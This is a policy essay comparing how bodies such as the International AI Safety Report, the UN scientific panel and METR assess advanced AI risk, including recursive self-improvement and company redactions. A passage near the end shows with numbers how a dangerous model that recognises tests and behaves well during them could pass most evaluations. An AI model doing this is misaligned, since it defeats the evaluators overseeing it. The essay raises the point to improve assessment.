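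The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. The US National Academies examined a narrower subject, the biological risks of AI, for the Defense Department. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), concluded that existing AI tools could help design simple structures such as toxins, but that none could design a completely new virus, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

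This was a statement about particular tools and tasks, so later experiments could test it. In September 2025, about six months after the report, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to write whole genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had used a natural virus of this kind as a template. The result is a good reason to revisit the question, though it does not refute the committee's judgement.

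### The evidence dilemma

Both international reports describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". According to the Safety Report, a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective or even harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The UN panel says that governments need evidence for important decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late".

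One objection is that this framing favours early regulation. It makes the harm from waiting sound much worse than the harm from acting, and the phrase "too late" implies that the danger is real. This objection is stronger against the UN panel, which does not describe the harm a mistaken early rule could do. Such a rule might delay a useful medical tool or protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply.

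Stephen Casper, who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and two colleagues argued in 2025 that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

Both objections are fair, because the dilemma does not by itself favour acting now or waiting. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and, if the danger is real, would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. A government that waits will adopt the rule only once evidence confirms the danger, and there is a 50% chance that the evidence will come too late. If the danger has a 5% chance of being real, the expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × (0.5 × $1 billion + 0.5 × $100 billion), or about $2.5 billion, so acting now is cheaper. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost of waiting is about $0.5 billion, so waiting is cheaper.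 The break-even point is about 2%.

The forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% would therefore choose differently from those who put it at 0.12%, even if they agreed on all the costs. Both reports describe the dilemma well, but an official needs at least a rough probability to resolve it, and neither report gives one for the most severe risks.

### How quickly findings became outdated

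FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which its makers keep unpublished so that AI models cannot memorise the answers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2030. By the time the UN panel reported in July, more than three years before 2030, the best score was already 88% on a set that also included harder problems.

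Forecasts also underestimated AI's progress at software work. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could complete 30-minute programming tasks about 80% of the time, and that the length of task they could complete at this success rate had been doubling about every seven months. If that trend had continued, agents would have reached three-hour tasks in about mid-2027. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached that length in METR's tests in spring 2026. Bengio and colleagues had made clear that they were only extending a trend, but a ministry that planned around it would have been a year behind.

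An annual report cannot avoid this problem entirely. If the next Safety Report appears in February 2027, officials will by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would increase fourfold to elevenfold in 14 months.

Findings about testing have lasted better because they concern the methods of measurement, so a higher score does not make them obsolete. The Safety Report warned that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. The UN panel made similar points in July.

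### Evidence that companies hold

Private companies hold some of the most important data for assessing AI, whereas nobody had the accident data needed to assess gain-of-function research. Bengio and colleagues noted that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The UN panel wrote that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". The Safety Report marks citations of work by AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can at least see when a claim depends on a developer's own research.

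Staff from METR, a non-profit and not an official body, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

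METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. In METR's main measurement, scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

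METR expressed its uncertainty more informatively than either international report did. It separated the statistical error from the effect of its own choices, and it labelled a guess as a guess. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have reached a different conclusion from it.

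Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But a company could give the same reason for withholding facts that were merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell which kind is missing. METR reduced the problem by negotiating the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

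Companies can also lose some uncertainty when they summarise their own evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a speed-up from AI that was significant but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample.

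After METR's result, a threefold speed-up in AI progress compared with 2018–2024 no longer looks remote, although superforecasters in the Safety Report gave it only an 8% chance. A chart in the UN report shows that the pace had already almost doubled from April 2024. A further increase of 1.9 times would put Anthropic at about 3.6 times the older pace, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers would put the field at about 2.6 times. The indices and starting dates do not match exactly, and the speed-up would have to last for two years. Four months before METR published its estimate, the UN panel had placed self-improving AI in the long term, without giving a date.

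Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, soon went further than METR. He presented the range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, which sounds more exact than METR's own wording, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. The public cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports or contradicts that extrapolation.

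### The assessments compared

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 | METR, November 2026 | US National Academies, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI and its emerging risks | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses | Speed of AI research at one company | AI and biological risks |
| Origin | 2023 summit of governments | UN General Assembly | Arrangement with Anthropic | US Defense Department |
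| Authors | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 appointed members | METR staff | Expert committee |
| Outside control of the text | None; reviewers advise | None | Anthropic can redact non-public information | Academy reviewers, but not the sponsor |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Undefined terms, other people's forecasts, four scenarios | Undefined terms, undated stages, list of open questions | Numerical ranges and labelled guesses | Findings on what specific tools can do |
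| Disagreement | Describes opposing expert views | "Broad consensus", with no disputed points named | Gives the view of most of the staff involved | Members may attach a dissent |
| Frequency | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on single subjects | Separate assessments | Single report |

The two international reports are less independent than the table suggests. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel. The panel cites the Safety Report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. An official who finds the same claim in both reports should therefore check whether the panel had a separate source for it.

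## Which procedures would suit assessments of advanced AI risk

Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report gives a probability for the most severe outcomes of AI, and METR's more exact figures cover only one company. A future assessment could borrow from the older bodies, but their procedures have different strengths. The earlier cases suggest six tests for choosing among them:

- The procedure works when the ceiling is unknown. Nobody knows the most that AI could eventually do, and an assessment that waits for the answer will come too late.
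- It keeps severe outcomes visible, even to officials who read only the summary.
- It shows disagreement, including the size of each camp and its reasons.
- Other people can check the finding later.
- The body can update it within months.
- It is hard to misread. Authors can try this out before publication by giving a draft to a few dozen officials and asking what probability they think it states.

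Some of these tests conflict. A quick update leaves less time for review, and officials can more easily mistake an extreme outcome for a forecast if it appears in the summary.

### How AI differs from the climate

Experts on AI have no shared theory of how AI progress works, whereas climate scientists agree on the physics of heat and radiation even though they argue about how much warming clouds will add. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. The participants often talked past each other because they had different models in mind. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the work, with each improvement speeding up the next. Others thought the extra research from the same automation might yield too little to keep the improvements compounding. Still others expected bottlenecks, or thought researchers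 would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do.

The bottleneck model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*) times faster. If 90% of the work goes 1,000 times faster, research as a whole speeds up only about tenfold, because people still do the other 10% at the old pace. If AI then takes over half of that remainder, the speed-up doubles to about twentyfold. Two experts who agree about what AI does today can therefore expect very different speed-ups if they disagree about how much of the last few per cent AI will take over.

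Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle this disagreement. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one camp could see a lack of general intelligence, while the other could blame poor software that someone would soon fix. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But that finding doesn't show whether bottlenecks are absent or just haven't started to matter.

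AI also changes much faster than the climate. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's at three. An AI assessment begun in 2020 on the IPCC's schedule would have appeared in 2026 or 2027, based on an outline that governments had approved before ChatGPT existed.

Much of the evidence about AI is private, unlike temperature records, which anyone can download. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. New transparency laws did not focus on such research. Even METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, but worked from records and interviews. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

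A finding that AI will probably automate its own development by 2030 could attract investment and bring the date forward, whereas the IPCC's reports don't change how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet. OpenAI already publicly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can.

Finally, AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently as a result, a problem that scientists do not face when they measure the atmosphere. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in half of all tests if it could not recognise them. Its chance of passing 20 independent tests would be about one in a million. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 5% of tests, and its chance of passing all 20 rises to 36%. Assessors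 who report that a model passed every test therefore also need to report how often it recognised that it was being tested.

### One claim in six forms

The claim that AI systems will do most AI research without human help by 2030 needs a sharper definition before anyone can assess it. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at how a company divides its computing power between experiments that people designed and experiments that AI designed. Counting tasks would not work, because AI systems could run thousands of trivial experiments while people made all the important decisions. Here the claim means that by the end of 2030, at least one leading company will use more than half of its research computing power on experiments that AI systems chose, ran and interpreted without human help. All the numbers in the six versions below are illustrative.

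In the IPCC's calibrated language, the finding might read:

> It is unlikely that AI systems will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2030 (low confidence).

Under the IPCC's guidance, an assessment would not include this sentence and would report only limited evidence and low agreement. That would be honest, but an official could not tell from it whether the chance was 1% or 60%. The sentence above gives a range, but many readers would misunderstand "low confidence", and nobody could check the range from a single outcome, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

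A conditional finding avoids having to forecast the whole path:

> If AI systems match the best human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects by the end of 2028, there is about a 60% chance that they will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2030.

The choice of condition matters a great deal. In the pilot study behind the Safety Report's figures, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters disagreed about the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Most of the disagreement disappeared when they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, because the superforecasters' median estimate more than doubled while the experts' hardly changed. They learned little from assuming success on day-long tasks, because many already expected it.

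The same approach failed for the consequences. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. Readers may also forget the condition, as some did with geoengineering. If the condition is never met, nobody can check the finding.

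A storyline puts the severe outcome in plain view:

> AI systems take over writing code and monitoring experiments, then designing experiments, and finally choosing research questions. Each model speeds up the development of the next. Staff stop reading most results because there are too many. Early signs would be a company letting AI design a quarter of its experiments, keeping its best model internal for more than six months, or no longer hiring junior research engineers.

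The order follows a "ladder" of research tasks by Toner and colleagues, and the signs are adapted from their list of indicators. They warn that evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation, and they suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. Hiring would be a late sign, because AI could sideline researchers before a company changed its recruitment.

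The storyline gives no probability, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. An assessment should therefore include a rival storyline in which people keep having to take on new kinds of research that AI cannot do. Companies could report whether this is happening, and their reports could support either storyline.

Expert elicitation would produce something like this:

> Company researchers gave a median probability of 45% that AI systems will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2030. The median was 15% among academic researchers and 6% among superforecasters. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 90%. The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI will learn to choose good research questions.

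This version shows the disagreement and its cause, and a body could repeat the exercise in a few weeks. The body could also score the forecasts, though one outcome would not settle much. The result would favour the company researchers over the superforecasters by 45 to 6 (7.5 to 1) if the claim came true, but would favour the superforecasters by only 94 to 55 (1.7 to 1) if it did not. The organisers should therefore add questions that resolve sooner, and should avoid reading much into small differences between medians. METR called some of the pilot's combined figures fragile because the 18 participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

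The gain-of-function assessment would suggest a ratio:

> If AI progress continues at twice its 2025 pace, AI systems are about three times as likely to do most AI research without human help by the end of 2030 as they would be at the 2025 pace.

A threefold ratio could mean 3% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 20%. For viruses, taking the ratio removed an unknown accident rate that applied to both sides. No similar unknown cancels for AI progress, because a bottleneck might stop fast and slow progress at different points. The baseline is also a problem. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Ratios work better for describing a measured pace than for forecasting an event.

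The last version follows the 2006 nanotechnology review, but names the experiments:

> Nobody can yet reliably predict whether AI systems will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2030. Companies should assign projects at random to teams with and without the latest AI agents. Independent reviewers should compare 50 pairs of month-long projects, each pair containing one by AI and one by people, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the AI's project in at least 32 pairs, this finding needs revision.

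With 50 pairs, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so 32 wins, or 64%, would be about two standard errors above an even split. Twenty-six wins would be very weak evidence of a difference.

Assessors have good reason to ask for experiments instead of more staff surveys. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. The AI tools in the trial are long out of date, but it still shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

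An official could still read "cannot predict" as "no need to prepare". This version also does not describe what would happen if the claim came true. The experiments depend on companies agreeing to run them.

| Form | Works with unknown ceiling | Keeps severe outcomes visible | Shows disagreement | Checkable later | Quick to update | Hard to misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC scales | Partly | No | Partly | Only over many findings | Partly | No |
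| Conditional finding | Yes | Partly | No | Only if the condition holds | Yes | Partly |
| Storyline with warning signs | Yes | Yes | Only with a rival storyline | The signs are | Yes | Partly |
| Probabilities by group | Yes | Only if the questions cover them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Risk relative to a baseline | Partly | No | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| "Cannot be predicted", with experiments | Yes | No | No | The experiments are | Partly | Partly |

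These ratings are judgements, but probabilities by group seem the best single choice, and a storyline supplies much of what they lack. A body could combine the two by asking each group how likely each warning sign in the storyline is to appear within a year. It could then score the forecasts every year, and officials would see what the signs might lead to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) supports a similar combination. It argues that a lack of historical data and unequal access to information will keep AI risk uncertain, but that assessors can reduce the uncertainty by tracing paths from hazard to harm and estimating how likely each path is.

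### Proposals for an assessment body

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They argued that lawmakers did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people have often compared the UN panel with the IPCC, and presents expert consensus as a basis for countries to cooperate on new technologies.

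A 2024 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative expressed doubt that one body could do everything. As *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises it, the UN should use its ability to bring governments together and accept that consensus on broad policy questions may come slowly. Another organisation could draw on academic expertise to assess extreme risks faster, and feed its results into the UN's work. This is close to what later happened, with the Safety Report and the UN panel running in parallel. However, both now publish yearly, so the UN process is faster, and the separate assessment slower, than the proposal implied.

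Researchers at the Oxford initiative made a more detailed proposal in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to industry or government. Four working groups would report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent subjects. The experts would include "all credible positions" on each question, both to make it easier to agree on a single text and to show readers how uncertain the subject is.

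A council of 40 governments would then approve the annual report. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues chose this over the IPCC's consensus rule because they thought timely publication mattered more, and because governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have approved.

The UN adopted a panel of 40 individual experts, which sets its own working methods, but not the government council. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports that these countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they left these out of the founding resolution.

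Other proposals would change who leads the assessment or what evidence it can use. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the job to one of the largest AI research conferences. Toner and colleagues want governments to improve access to indicators of AI research automation, such as how companies divide spending between staff and AI agents. Their proposal seems more useful, because new experts would still lack the same data.

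### False precision, slowness and political capture

Companies' probabilities of AI risk are also open to the complaint that they are only guesses expressed as numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot easily trust a developer's probabilities if nobody else can reproduce them. It suggests using language models in place of human experts in a structured elicitation, so that others can repeat the procedure. This would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but several copies of a model could all make the same mistake.

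A simpler remedy, which answers the criticism of false precision without returning to vague words, is to report a range and the strength of the knowledge behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who judges an event to be at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses but no more likely than one head in one toss, a range of 25% to 50%. The assessor also describes the evidence, so that an official can decide whether to gather more before acting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes also considering how mature the underlying theories are. This seems particularly relevant to the automation of AI research, for which experts have several incompatible models.

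Slowness is harder to avoid. Half-yearly reports would help only if companies supplied recent data. Faster publication also usually means weaker review. Oweke points out that the UN panel's short thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. One compromise would be to update numbers and warning signs every few months under fixed rules, and to reassess the underlying arguments once a year.

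Political capture can come from governments or from companies. Under a consensus rule, a single government can block a sentence. The proposal by Morse and colleagues would prevent this, but 27 of the 40 governments could still rewrite a sentence against the experts' advice. Requiring the experts' original wording to remain visible beside any amendment would reduce this danger.

Governments may ignore a panel's findings even if they are kept out of its work. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States' opposition matters more than the vote suggests because several of the leading AI companies are based there.

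Company influence is also a concern. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel's first report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Excluding industry entirely would deprive the panel of knowledge it cannot easily get elsewhere. Morse and colleagues would keep people with industry ties off the main committee but allow up to three in each working group, and would consult companies through a separate council. This division is sensible, provided that the people who write the conclusions can question what the companies tell them.

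Assessments also need rules for access to private evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, and METR assessed the redactions as well as the argument. An official body could require the same arrangement, so that readers would at least have an outsider's opinion on whether the redacted material mattered.

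### Thresholds agreed in advance

Because a finding alone does not determine what a government should do, governments could set thresholds by agreeing that a certain result will trigger a certain action. They would need to settle what to measure, who measures it, how sure they must be of the result and what action follows. Agreeing on this early makes it harder for anyone to change the threshold once they know who will lose from it.

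Morse and colleagues wanted their working group on capabilities and risks to propose thresholds. Governments should choose among them, because the choice depends on how they weigh safety against the benefits of faster progress. Experts can still help by working out how much warning a threshold gives.

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. Test results reach officials after four months, and the safeguards take another six to set up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will double twice in those ten months. The threshold for starting work on the safeguards therefore has to be 40 hours, a quarter of the 160-hour danger level. In general, for a danger level L, a total delay T and a doubling time d, the threshold is L × 2^(−T/d). With the same delay, the threshold would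 be about 28 hours if task length doubled every four months and 59 hours if it doubled every seven.

Because of measurement error, a threshold of "twice as fast" is incomplete unless it also specifies how certain the assessor must be. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, just short of a doubling. Reading its 95% interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A rule that required a doubling to be more likely than not would not have triggered, while a rule that required at least a 25% chance of one would have.

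### What Anthropic's threshold offers an official body

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. The policy applies should the company "observe or expect" this.

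On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

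There is a good case for counting expectations as evidence, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. An official body that waited for observed results could make the same mistake, and it would usually receive those results later than the company.

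But the public cannot assess this expectation. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models because of the redactions. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an earlier Anthropic prediction and thought "we expect" sounded like a probability above 50%, and "could" more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%.

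An official body could keep the rule and require a forecast that others can score. For example, a company might have to state that it sees a 70% chance of progress at twice the baseline rate over the next 12 months, and name the index that will measure it. The body should then make its own estimate, because a company selling shares has a reason to exaggerate its progress and one that fears regulation has a reason to play it down.

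The consequences of crossing the threshold also need to be clearer. Anthropic said in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

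This reluctance is understandable, since a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to its rivals, but it means no one is bound to take the strictest measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and recommends a conditional safety treaty. It cites a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to coordinate pauses according to the results of safety evaluations. A shared threshold for pausing would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, but countries would have to trust the same measurements. That would be difficult while companies hold most of the evidence and the United States opposes the UN's panel.
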